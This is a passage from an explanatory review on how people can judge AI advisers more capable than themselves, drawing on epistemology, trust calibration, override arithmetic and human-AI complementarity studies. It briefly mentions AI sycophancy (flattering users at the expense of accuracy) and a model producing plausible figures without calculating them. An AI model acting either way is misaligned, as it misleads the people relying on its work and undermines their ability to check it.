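# How people could develop skills for engaging with AI systems of far greater capacity than themselves

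## The question and the concepts it needs

People increasingly use AI systems that know more than they do about a subject and whose work they cannot fully check. Researchers in education, psychology, testing and AI safety have begun to ask which skills let a person use such a system well, whether those skills can be taught, and whether regular use of AI builds or weakens them. The answers depend largely on the capability gap, the difference between what the AI can do on a task and what the person using it can do alone.

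Suppose the treasurer of a housing cooperative, an accountant, asks an AI system whether the building should replace its gas boilers with heat pumps. Within an hour she has forty well-written pages containing heat-loss estimates for every flat, a comparison of suppliers, an interpretation of the subsidy rules, a fifteen-year cash-flow model and a recommendation to go ahead. She can follow the cash-flow model but can't judge the heat-loss estimates, and the members vote on Thursday.

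Her work here splits into four tasks, which call on different abilities. She had to say what she wanted. If she never mentioned that two residents are too frail to spend a January week without heating, the installation schedule will not allow for them. She had to decide what to delegate. She could sensibly hand over the heat-loss arithmetic, but the members should decide how much debt the poorer ones carry. She now has to judge the result, and the gap in capacity matters here because she can audit the cash flow line by line but would not notice a heat-loss figure that was wrong by half. She will also have to answer for using the result, since the members will vote on her recommendation and will ring her if the flats are cold.

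She can do some of the judging by verification, which means checking the answer without having to trust whoever gave it. She can read the subsidy rules herself, or pay an engineer to recompute three of the flats. She can infer very little from the document's polish. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that grew out of a workshop of 70 researchers, cites earlier studies in which users took fluent or confident output as evidence of correctness. A human consultant would also have a reputation, a recognised role and some form of liability. People rely on such cues to make sense of a colleague's mistake, and Chen and colleagues observe that AI systems lack them.

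### A wide gap and an uneven one

In late 2026, the leading AI systems write and repair large programs, produce new mathematics, and work as agents, meaning they carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. They are also good enough at ordinary office work to make tests harder to design. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) set out to write workplace tasks that would show how much a candidate adds to an AI assistant, so they needed tasks the assistant would not pass by itself. In about 700 simulated runs with a current model, they found that many familiar ways of making a task hard no longer worked.

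They did find tasks that candidates could rarely pass by sending the AI's reply unchanged. In their grading tests, only one in 155 of these copiers reached the passing standard. Some of their designs defeat copying because the information needed for a good answer arrives only after the copier has asked the AI, which has nothing to do with the AI's ability. Others exploit a mistake that the model makes when left alone and that a careful person would not send. Those mistakes reflect real gaps in the AI's competence, which are hard to identify from outside. Peh and colleagues warn that two versions of a task that are equally hard for people, and differ only in surface details, can differ considerably in difficulty for the model. A user who has watched the AI succeed at one task therefore knows less than they might think about how it will do on a similar one.

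Earlier research that they review shows that, because of this unevenness, a person who relies on an assistant for work beyond its abilities can do worse than with no assistant. Across many experiments, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but often did worse than the better of the two working alone. Chen and colleagues define complementarity as the pair doing better than either the person or the AI alone. When the AI is far more capable, the pair has to beat the AI's own score, so the person has to improve work that is already better than anything they could have produced. That is still possible, as when the treasurer cannot improve the heat-loss estimates but can add what she knows about the two frail residents.

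### Trust, reliance and override

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), whose scheme Peh and colleagues take up, distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse here means relying on automation too much, regardless of intentions, and disuse means relying on it too little. Abuse means imposing automation without regard for the people it affects. That is a failing of managers and designers, so users can't fix it by becoming more skilled.

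Lee and See (2004) treated trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The aim they described is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) adopts the term from them. Overtrust exceeds the system's reliability and undertrust falls below it. The specific task matters a great deal when the gap between person and system is uneven. If the treasurer trusts all forty pages equally, she will almost certainly be wrong about some of them, because the arithmetic may be close to flawless while the account of the subsidy rules is a year out of date.

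Haritz and colleagues argue that to arrive at calibrated trust, a user needs a sufficiently accurate mental model of the system, covering what it can do, when it is likely to succeed and where it fails. They conclude that schools should make calibration an explicit aim of teaching about machine learning. In one of their lessons, pupils sort animal cards by hand, draw the sorting rules as a decision tree, and then program the tree. The argument rests on earlier research, not on a trial of the lessons. Understanding a decision tree about animals also falls far short of being able to judge where a leading AI system will make mistakes about heat loss.

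People can also learn from experience how far to trust an AI system. They learn how far to trust weather forecasts without studying meteorology, because they can check each forecast against the next day's weather. Chen and colleagues describe a programmer who grows wary of a coding assistant after some bad suggestions and relaxes again as it proves reliable. This works where errors come to light quickly. The treasurer, however, will need several winters to learn how well her heat pumps work, and by then several newer systems will have succeeded the one she consulted.

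Trust is an attitude, and it affects the cooperative only through people's behaviour. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong answers. Under-reliance means rejecting right ones, often by an override, in which the person replaces the AI's answer with another. Peh and colleagues insist on measuring over-reliance and under-reliance together. They treat checking as a detection task, with one rate for how often the person corrects wrong answers and another for how often they change right ones.

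A little arithmetic shows why both are needed. Take an analysis with 100 separate statements, of which 10 are wrong. A reader who accepts everything ends up with 90 right. A suspicious reader who fixes 8 of the errors but also spoils 20 correct statements ends up with 78. A more discriminating one, who fixes 7 and spoils 2, gets 95. In general, let e be the share of statements that are wrong, H the share of wrong statements that the reader puts right, and F the share of right statements that the reader spoils. Overriding improves the document only if eH is greater than (1 − e)F, which is to say if

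H / F > (1 − e) / e.

If 10% of an AI's statements are wrong, a reader must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong statement as a right one for the changes to fix more errors than they introduce. At an error rate of 1%, the reader must be more than 99 times as likely. This treats every error as equally serious, but in real documents one wrong total can matter more than fifty minor mistakes. Even so, checking an AI's work clearly gets harder as the AI improves. General scepticism helps with an unreliable adviser but does harm with a reliable one, unless the sceptic can tell which statements to doubt.

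### Effects with AI and effects of AI

Working with a technology can affect both the quality of the work and the person doing it. Salomon and colleagues (1991) gave the field its standard way of distinguishing the two. "Effects with" a technology are changes in what someone achieves while working in partnership with it. "Effects of" a technology are lasting changes in the person, including in what they can do afterwards without it. In the study of AI, the first corresponds to assisted performance, the quality of work done while the AI is available, and the second to retained competence, what a person can still do after it is taken away.

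Assisted performance can rise while retained competence rises, falls or stays the same. Calculators are the best-documented precedent. Peh and colleagues cite Hembree and Dessart's review of research up to the 1980s, which found that pupils who used calculators alongside traditional instruction kept their pencil-and-paper skills, except in grade 4. This is mildly reassuring, but it may not carry over to AI assistants. A calculator leaves its user to decide what to compute, whereas an AI assistant can often take over that decision as well, which makes it less obvious what the user is still practising.

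AI can also have a short-term effect on whether people understand what they have just produced. Peh and colleagues designed a test in which the candidate submits the work, the examiners switch off the AI, and the candidate answers questions about the work. An answer counts as right if it correctly describes what the work says, even where the work is mistaken. The test therefore distinguishes submitting something wrong from not knowing what one has submitted, two failures that are easy to confuse. The nearest precedent they find is in programming courses, where roughly one student in three had trouble explaining a program they had handed in, even though many of those programs passed every test.

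Both kinds of effect matter for the treasurer's meeting on Thursday. The members get the joint product, and it makes no difference to them who drafted which page. Peh and colleagues similarly hold that whoever sends the work is responsible for it, however they made it. But the treasurer cannot defend or correct a document she does not understand, and her one reliable check, the audit of the cash flow, is a skill she learned by building such models herself. If an AI builds them for her for the next five years, will she still be able to find an error in one? The learning experiments address a question of this kind, though over much shorter periods.

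### What the competence frameworks ask of people

AI literacy is the usual name for the knowledge and habits that let someone understand, use and evaluate AI, and several groups have tried to write down what it involves for non-specialists. The most influential early account, *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020), draws a list of competencies from 150 documents and arranges them under five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it and how people perceive it. People do not need to know how to program. The competency closest to the treasurer's problem is identifying which types of problem AI handles well and which are harder for it, then using that knowledge to decide when to use AI and when to rely on human skills.

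That advice needs a reasonably stable list of what each side is good at. Long and Magerko listed AI as suited to finding patterns in large amounts of data, repetition and decisions in controlled environments, and people as suited to most tasks that involve creativity, emotion, social interaction or carrying knowledge from one field to another. This was a fair summary in 2020, but anyone who still used it to decide what to delegate in late 2026 would keep a lot of work that AI does better. Long and Magerko did expect change, and their competencies include the ability to imagine future AI and its effects on the world. However, they treated this as an exercise in foresight and did not extend it to handling a system more capable than its user.

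UNESCO's framework for students (2024) sets out twelve competencies under four headings: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and the design of AI systems. It emphasizes human agency and understanding how the technology is made. None of the four is about judging an answer in a field the student has not mastered.

In June 2026, the OECD and the European Commission launched the final version of their AILit Framework for primary and secondary schools. Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, reports that the consultation before the launch drew comments from more than 2,000 people. The framework has nineteen competences in four domains (engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it), and it covers reliance on AI in more detail than its predecessors. Learners decide whether to accept, revise or reject an output and justify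 the decision. They also break a problem into steps, assign each step to a person or an AI, set checkpoints, and change the assignments if the work goes off course. Rowe stresses that learners should also be able to decide when not to use AI.

In the framework's classroom exercises for accepting or rejecting an AI's output, pupils compare its solution to a mathematics problem with the method their teacher has shown them, check its restaurant tips for their home town, and test its account of a historical event against trusted sources. In each case, a person or a book is already a better authority than the AI. The exercises teach a sound habit of verification, but they are only a beginning for pupils who will later face output that neither a teacher nor a textbook can settle. The choice of exercises follows from the framework's premise that AI "lacks emotions, ethical reasoning, critical thinking,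 context and originality" but simulates them, which would always make the human the better judge in the end.

Dakan and Feller (2025), in *The AI Fluency Framework*, written for higher education, come closest to the four tasks in the treasurer's case. They name four competencies, for which UT Austin's *The AI Fluency Framework* gives short definitions:

- Delegation is setting goals and deciding whether, when and how to engage with AI. Anthropic's *AI Fluency*, a glossary for the courses that the AI company helped to produce, adds that people should understand their goals and the nature of the work before they involve AI.
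- Description is explaining those goals well enough to get useful output and behaviour.
- Discernment is accurately assessing how useful the output and behaviour are.
- Diligence is taking responsibility for what one does with AI.

Dakan and Feller apply the four competencies to three ways of working with AI. In automation, the AI carries out a specific task on instruction. In augmentation, the person and the AI think through a problem together. In agency, the person configures an AI to act independently on their behalf later. Anthropic (2026) has since used the framework to define 24 behaviours, only 11 of which researchers can observe directly in chats.

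None of the four frameworks treats an AI more capable than its user as the normal case. Dakan and Feller's framework allows for one, since its definitions do not specify which party is more capable. Description and diligence apply with little change when the gap is wide, because somebody still has to tell the AI about the frail residents and somebody has to answer to the members. Delegation partly applies, as long as people do not base it on a fixed list of human strengths. Discernment is the hardest to apply, because the treasurer lacks the means to assess an output accurately, and telling her to do so does not provide them. The frameworks also do not establish whether anyone has the skills they describe, and most of the scales researchers have built to measure those skills rely on self-ratings.

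### How near the evidence comes to a large gap

Few studies test how well people cope with a system far more capable than they are. One reason is that researchers need to know the right answer to score a person's judgement, and fewer people can supply it as the gap between person and system widens. The available evidence falls into seven kinds, each of which either works around this problem in its own way or covers only gaps too small to cause it.

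- Theory can assume a gap of any size and ask what a less knowledgeable judge could still work out. It yields arguments and proofs, whose assumptions may or may not hold for real people and real systems.
- Measurement studies ask whether working well with AI is a distinct skill. They use live AI systems, mostly on questions of ordinary difficulty with known answers. On many of those questions the AI alone does well, so there is a gap, but a modest one.
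- Some experiments create a gap on purpose, by choosing judges who lack the relevant knowledge or by withholding it from them, while experts keep the answer key. Of all the experimental work this bears most directly on the treasurer's problem, though the gap is only as wide as the distance between a novice and an expert.
- Trials of training, and of changes to how the AI behaves, show what shifts people's reliance. Their tasks tend to be ones where the experimenter knows exactly which of the AI's answers are wrong.
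- In learning experiments the AI is often far ahead of the learner. It is seldom ahead of the learner's teacher, who can set and mark the test that follows.
- Chess and Go offer the widest gap and the longest record, since programs there have been stronger than every human player for years. Both games also say plainly who won, and mathematics has proofs that a computer can check. A housing cooperative has nothing of the kind.
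- Observation of everyday use catches people with current systems on their own problems, including some that are beyond them. It records what they did, and usually cannot say whether they were right to do it.

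## Theory: how someone can judge an adviser who knows more

Laypeople had to judge experts long before there were AI systems. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Much of the modern discussion goes back to Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), which starts by observing that most of what anyone believes rests on evidence that other people hold. Hardwig believed that relativity physics is correct, but he could not read the papers that support it because he had failed to master first-year calculus.

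A layperson can have good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for a belief. Hardwig held that this is enough to make the layperson's belief rational, even if she has not done the research, could not do it, cannot assess it and may not understand it. A rational person will therefore sometimes refuse to think for herself. She may raise objections, but the expert has to judge them, because only someone with the expert's training can tell how strong they are. She can still refuse to defer if she suspects that the expert stands to gain, is lying or is protecting colleagues. Specialists depend on others in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team arrived at a given number in it.

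On this view the treasurer is right not to redo the heat-loss estimates herself, but she needs grounds for thinking her adviser carried out the inquiry. An engineer who hands over forty figures has normally calculated them, but a language model can write forty plausible figures without calculating anything. She therefore has to find out whether it did the calculations.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

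Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that a layperson's trust could be better informed than Hardwig's account seems to allow. He imagined a novice who hears two experts disagree and has no time to become an expert. The novice can consider the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and whether other experts agree with them. All five kinds of evidence have counterparts for an AI adviser, though some are much less useful.

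**Arguments.** Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice can't check, but she can still see how well two experts answer each other. If one answers every point and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. Goldman also considers quickness and smoothness as signs of expertise, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. Smoothness is almost worthless as a sign of expertise in an AI system, since the same system will write a polished case for either side of most questions. Current AI systems do express doubt, contrary to Lange's claim in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt, but a user still has to learn how well their doubts match their errors.

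**Agreement.** A guru's slavish followers add nothing to the guru's word. In Goldman's Bayesian treatment, a second expert's agreement is further evidence only if

P(second agrees | first is right) > P(second agrees | first is wrong).

Suppose two AI systems each answer 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they will both be right on about 81 questions and both wrong on about 1, so when they agree, they are right 99% of the time. Now suppose they learned from much the same text and share half their errors. They are both right on 85 questions and both wrong on 5, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If they share all their errors, asking the second system adds nothing. A treasurer who asks three assistants from different companies the same question has less confirmation than it appears, and she can't easily tell how much less. An engineer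 who visits the building and measures the radiators is more likely to be independent, because the engineer uses a different method.

**Credentials.** An AI system's closest equivalent to a credential is its score on an examination or benchmark. Peh and colleagues reviewed research which found that, even for people, performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on another. The link is probably weaker still for AI, because its competence is so uneven.

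An adviser's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The company that trains an AI adviser also has an interest, because it wants customers, although Lange counts freedom from social and economic pressure among the attractions of such an adviser. Training that rewards answers people like can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The user has to watch for a bias towards her own opinions, which may be harder to notice than a bias towards a drug company's product.

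Goldman thinks an adviser's track record may be the novice's best evidence. Ordinary people cannot calculate the date of an eclipse, but they can see whether it happens on the day predicted. If someone keeps predicting eclipses correctly, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that this person has some special way of knowing about them. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work. Luck is an unlikely explanation because there are so many possible wrong answers.

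An AI system's track record is easier to check than a person's. A juror, as Goldman points out, cannot look up an expert witness's past performance, but anyone can put a hundred questions with known answers to an AI system in an afternoon. The treasurer could ask hers to calculate from its heat-loss figures how much gas the building should have burned last winter, then compare the answer with the bills. But the record soon goes out of date, and Peh and colleagues would repeat their measurements after any change to the model or its instructions.

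### Whether an expert's word should replace one's own reasons

When the evidence is good and the user accepts that the adviser is more reliable than she is, philosophers disagree about what she should do with her own opinion. Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) defends preemption, the view that an authority's belief should replace the listener's own reasons. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) explains that, under preemption, the listener still has those reasons but does not weigh them against the authority's word, much as a driver at a red light does not weigh the law against being in a hurry.

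The main argument for preemption, from Joseph Raz, is that it makes the listener more accurate. Suppose she gives the authority's view extra weight but sometimes still goes with her own. She is wrong as often as the authority when she follows it, and as often as she was before when she doesn't, which is more often. So she does best by always following the authority. Zagzebski also cites experiments on prediction. If a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one otherwise, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green 75% of the time, which makes them right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time.

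Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, argues for preemption from the nature of trust. Parents who install cameras to watch the babysitter, just as a precaution, do not trust the babysitter. Likewise, a listener who insists on weighing all the evidence as a precaution does not trust the speaker. But Keren thinks Zagzebski models experts too closely on governments. A government can create a reason to drive on the left by ordering it. An expert can only pass on good reasons she already has, and if she has none, her word is misleading.

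It is disputed whether an AI system has reasons that it could pass on. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions, and rejects the idea that people have an obligation to rely on them. Lange in effect replies that an AI system has authority if it is reliably better placed than the user. The dispute makes little difference to someone deciding whether to act on an answer, because even if an AI's answer is more like a thermometer reading than a colleague's testimony, people sensibly rely on thermometers that have proved accurate.

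Lackey's objections to preemption are more troubling. Someone raised among white supremacists may carefully judge that the group's teachings will survive her reflection better than her own conclusions would. On Zagzebski's account, it would then be rational for her to believe them. A churchgoer whose trusted pastor declares women morally inferior to men would have no grounds to reject the claim, because the pastor's word would have replaced all her evidence against it. Lackey prefers to think of experts as advisers, and in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) she concludes that it is not a sound general policy either to always add an authority's reasons to one's own or to always replace one's own with them.

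Lange takes the dispute to AI and comes down on the side of weighing. A user should withhold or reconsider deference to an AI system in four circumstances:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the AI plausibly did not consider.

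Otherwise she defers. Lange presents this as an alternative to preemption, but it looks more like preemption with exceptions, since a user who finds none of the four should accept the answer whatever she thinks of it. The first exception could also apply so often that users would rarely defer. Narrow medical-imaging systems come close to meeting Lange's standard after rigorous clinical validation, but a general-purpose assistant has no comparable list of validated subjects.

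The last exception matters most when the gap is wide. Raz's argument assumes that the listener has no other relevant information, but the treasurer knows about the two frail residents. As Lange suggests, she can tell the AI about them and ask for a new assessment, instead of weighing that knowledge against its recommendation herself. This uses both her knowledge and the AI's abilities, provided that the AI doesn't change its recommendation merely because she objected.

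### When overriding helps

Raz also assumes that people are no more accurate than usual when they disagree with the authority. That is an empirical matter. The condition for improving the document with 100 statements carries over to a question with two possible answers, where overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one. Let a be the probability that the AI is right, and let H and F again be the rates at which the user changes wrong and right answers. Then

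joint accuracy = a(1 − F) + (1 − a)H.

This beats the AI's own score, a, only if

H / F > a / (1 − a).

On questions with more than two options, H should count only the overrides that reach the right answer, which makes the condition harder to meet.

Consider a fairly good checker, who overrides 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy with the checker | Share of her overrides that are correct |
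|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.845 | 84% |
| 0.90 | 0.915 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 0.9465 | 11% |

Her skill is the same in every row. Since H/F is 12, she helps when the AI is right less than 12 times in 13 (about 92%) and does harm when it is right more often than that. This is because when nearly all the answers are right, most of the ones that look wrong to her are actually right. Raz's advice never to depart from the authority would serve her well with the 99% system but badly with the 70% one.

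She could respond to a better AI by objecting less often. Peh and colleagues model checking with signal detection theory, which has separate measures for how well a person tells wrong answers from right ones and how readily she objects. The first measure is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of wrong answers she objects to, F is the share of right answers she objects to, and z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. For this checker, d′ is about 1.9. If it stays at 1.9 and she picks the best threshold for objecting to an AI that is right 99% of the time, she will override about 7% of its wrong answers and 0.04% of its right ones, and the pair will be right about 99.03% of the time. She no longer lowers the AI's accuracy, but she adds only three right answers in ten thousand. To add much more by overriding, she would need to get better at telling right answers from wrong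 ones, perhaps by having information that the AI lacks.

### Formal conditions and seven sets of clinical data

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive conditions for a person and an AI together to do better than either alone. Their central condition, Human Correction, holds when the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the final decision follows the person's answer over the AI's. In the example above, that means the last column must exceed 50%. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the pair to beat both the person and the AI, provided that the AI is more accurate than the person and the final decision never departs from an answer on which both agree. Without the agreement assumption, they obtain two inequalities, one equivalent to the override condition and the other its counterpart for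 beating the person alone.

They also discuss a theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) that no fixed rule for combining the two judgements can generally achieve this if it considers only each party's overall accuracy. The user needs to know something about the particular case. The psychologist Paul Meehl called the clearest such cases "broken leg" cases. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. The treasurer's frail residents are such a case.

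Campagner and colleagues tested their conditions on seven datasets in which clinicians made an initial diagnosis, saw a real or simulated AI's answer, and then made a final decision. Their published counts are enough to calculate H and F.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | H | F | H/F | Break-even H/F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 66% | 20.0% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
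| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 29% | 17.3% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 49% | 16.3% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Small-bowel lesions, endoscopy | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 39% | 9.9% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 86% | 11.2% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 63% | 10.4% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 42% | 5.5% | 7.6 | 2.7 |

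The pair did better than either partner alone in the last three tasks, where the clinicians were more accurate than the AI. In the four tasks where the AI was more accurate, the clinicians made its answers worse on balance. The AI's lead in those four was only 3 to 11 percentage points, far less than the gap between the treasurer and her adviser on heat loss. These were not controlled comparisons, and seven data sets are too few for a firm conclusion.

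Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts suggest that the losses came mainly from clinicians trusting their own first answer too much. In these four tasks, clinicians whose first diagnosis was right kept it against a wrong AI more than 84% of the time. They also tended to keep a wrong first diagnosis when the AI was right, in 59% of such cases for the heart traces and 84% for the knee scans. Campagner and colleagues recommend having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, to guard against over-reliance. All seven studies did this, and it may have made the clinicians more reluctant to change their minds.

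### Unequal costs and the option to investigate

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose instead that the AI declares an old boiler flue safe, and that a proportion a of such verdicts are right. Let L be the loss from accepting the verdict when it is wrong, and K the loss from rejecting it when it is right. Overriding now pays if

H / F > [a / (1 − a)] × (K / L).

If missing a carbon monoxide leak is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary repair, the threshold for an AI that is right 99% of the time falls from 99 to about 2. The checker with a ratio of 12, who did harm when all errors were equally bad, is now well worth having. If wrongly overriding the AI is the more dangerous mistake, the threshold rises.

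The user can also investigate before she replaces anything. Suppose that an investigation always finds the right answer and costs k, against a loss of L for an error that gets through. Investigating whatever looks wrong to her pays if

H / F > [a / (1 − a)] × k / (L − k).

If investigating an answer is a twentieth as bad as making an error, the threshold for the same AI is about 5.2, and the checker passes again. She investigates 5.6% of the answers. About nine in ten of these turn out to be right, but accuracy rises from 0.99 to 0.996. When she overrode the same answers on her own judgement, accuracy fell to 0.9465. Someone who works with a very reliable AI should therefore usually treat the feeling that something is wrong as a reason to investigate, unless a missed error would be so harmful that it is better to act at once.

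### Why checking can be easier than producing

All this assumes that an investigation can settle the question, and that the effort it takes is small compared with the harm an error would do. Some problems meet this condition easily because a solution is far harder to find than to check. Someone who factorises 1,000,009 by hand, dividing by one prime number after another, will reject 61 primes before reaching 293, but someone who is told that the answer is 293 × 3,413 can confirm it with one multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, finding the factors can take an enormous amount of computing, while a computer can do the multiplication in a fraction of a second. The check works equally well whether or not the source of the factors is trustworthy.

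A formal proof has the same advantage. Each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a rule from a fixed list, so a simple program can check the whole proof, however it was found. Mathematicians now use such programs to check proofs that AI systems produce. The reader still has to make sure that the theorem matches what she wanted to know, which is a smaller task but one that no program can do for her.

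In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying. Suppose a man who can't tell red from green has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says one is red and the other green. He shows her the balls, puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks her whether he did. She will always know if the balls differ in colour, but if they don't, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty right answers he can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

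In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier checks a claim by questioning a prover. Adi Shamir later proved that a fast verifier asking random questions can check the answer to any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take astronomically long. The verifier's chance of being fooled can be made as small as desired, though not zero, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. Debate, a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides, grew out of this work. Researchers have since tried it with human judges.

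The treasurer can borrow part of the method. After the AI has committed to a figure for every flat, she can pick three flats at random and have an engineer recompute their figures. In a large building, she has about an 88% chance of catching at least one error if half the figures are wrong, but only a 27% chance if one in ten is wrong. Spot checks are therefore much better at finding widespread errors than isolated ones. The mathematical protocols avoid this problem by having the prover restate the calculation so that a single false step causes errors in most of the places the verifier might check, but nobody knows how to do that for a report on heat pumps.

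### Where checking fails

Many requests are too vague for anyone to check the answer this way. "Find the factors of this number" fully defines success, but "advise us on whether to replace the boilers" does not. The treasurer can check the plan only against the requirements she thought to write down.

Long arguments are also harder to judge. If an argument has 200 steps and the AI gets each one right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, there is an 18% chance that at least one step is wrong. A reader who misses 40% of real errors and wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps will raise about ten false alarms and may still miss a real error. Formal proofs can be far longer without this problem, because the program that checks them makes almost no mistakes. An argument in ordinary language has no such checker, and its steps often depend on one another in ways that a reader checking them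 one at a time will miss.

Advice on questions of value is harder still to judge. Lackey, discussing disagreement between experts, quotes Sarah McGrath's point that experts are easiest to identify when there is an independent check on who is getting things right, and that there is no such check in morality. The cooperative's members have to decide how much debt its poorer households should carry so that the building can stop burning gas. An AI system can work out the repayments and set out the arguments on each side. But if it also recommends an answer, the members will have no later event to check it against, as they would with a predicted eclipse.

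## Measurement: is working with AI a skill of its own?

The more accurate an AI is, the more discerning a person has to be to improve on its answers, so one would expect people to make a strong AI's answers worse more often than better. Experiments mostly support this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On the measures the experimenters chose, people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

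When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a research team that used the same procedure for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI over themselves. If so, that is a problem for anyone working with a much more capable AI.

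In more than 95% of these systems the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. That may be a poor way to combine them. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses, in which pooling the judgements of medical professionals and AI systems gave more accurate results than either group alone, because the two make different kinds of error. So human judgement can improve accuracy when it is pooled with the AI's, even where a person choosing between her own answer and the AI's does not improve it.

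Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used older kinds of AI that did not generate text or images. The same team's self-updating successor, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), now covers 1,955 comparisons with people working alone and puts the gain from AI at 0.53 standard deviations, close to the earlier figure. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people working with AI scored 0.35 below whichever of the two did better alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can supervise advanced AI, had noted that this shortfall disappeared from the 2024 data when only studies from 2022–23 were counted. That might have been the start of an improvement, but the newer figure shows no sign of one.

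The experiments may have underestimated people by giving them little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. When participants received both feedback and the AI's explanations, they and the AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone, by 0.30 standard deviations, though the true figure could be zero. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31 standard deviations.

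No study in the set varied feedback within a single experiment, so Berger and colleagues are comparing studies that also used different tasks, and feedback may not be the cause. It is still a plausible cause, because people can learn how far to trust an AI's explanations by seeing how often the answers that come with them turn out to be right.

### Measuring two abilities

These averages don't show whether some people are better than others at working with AI, beyond being better at the task itself. Raw scores don't show this either, because someone who scores well with AI may know the subject, or may have had a good AI or easy questions.

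Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, separate these possibilities with item response theory, which testing organisations use to compare people who have answered different questions. It places people and questions on one scale, and the chance of a right answer depends on how far the person's ability exceeds the question's difficulty:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

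Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. That chance rises to 73% if their ability is one unit above the difficulty and falls to 27% if it is one unit below. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit everybody's answers at once. Someone who gets two out of three hard questions right can therefore receive a higher ability estimate than someone who gets three easy ones right.

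Riedl and Weidmann applied this to 11,008 answers that another team had collected from 667 people. Participants answered three multiple-choice questions alone, then nine more with an AI chatbot. The questions came from a pool of 396 on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and participants earned ten cents for each correct answer. They were randomly assigned either GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. On average, about 5 people answered each question alone and about 15 answered it with AI, which makes it possible to tell whether a wrong answer reflects a hard question or a weak participant.

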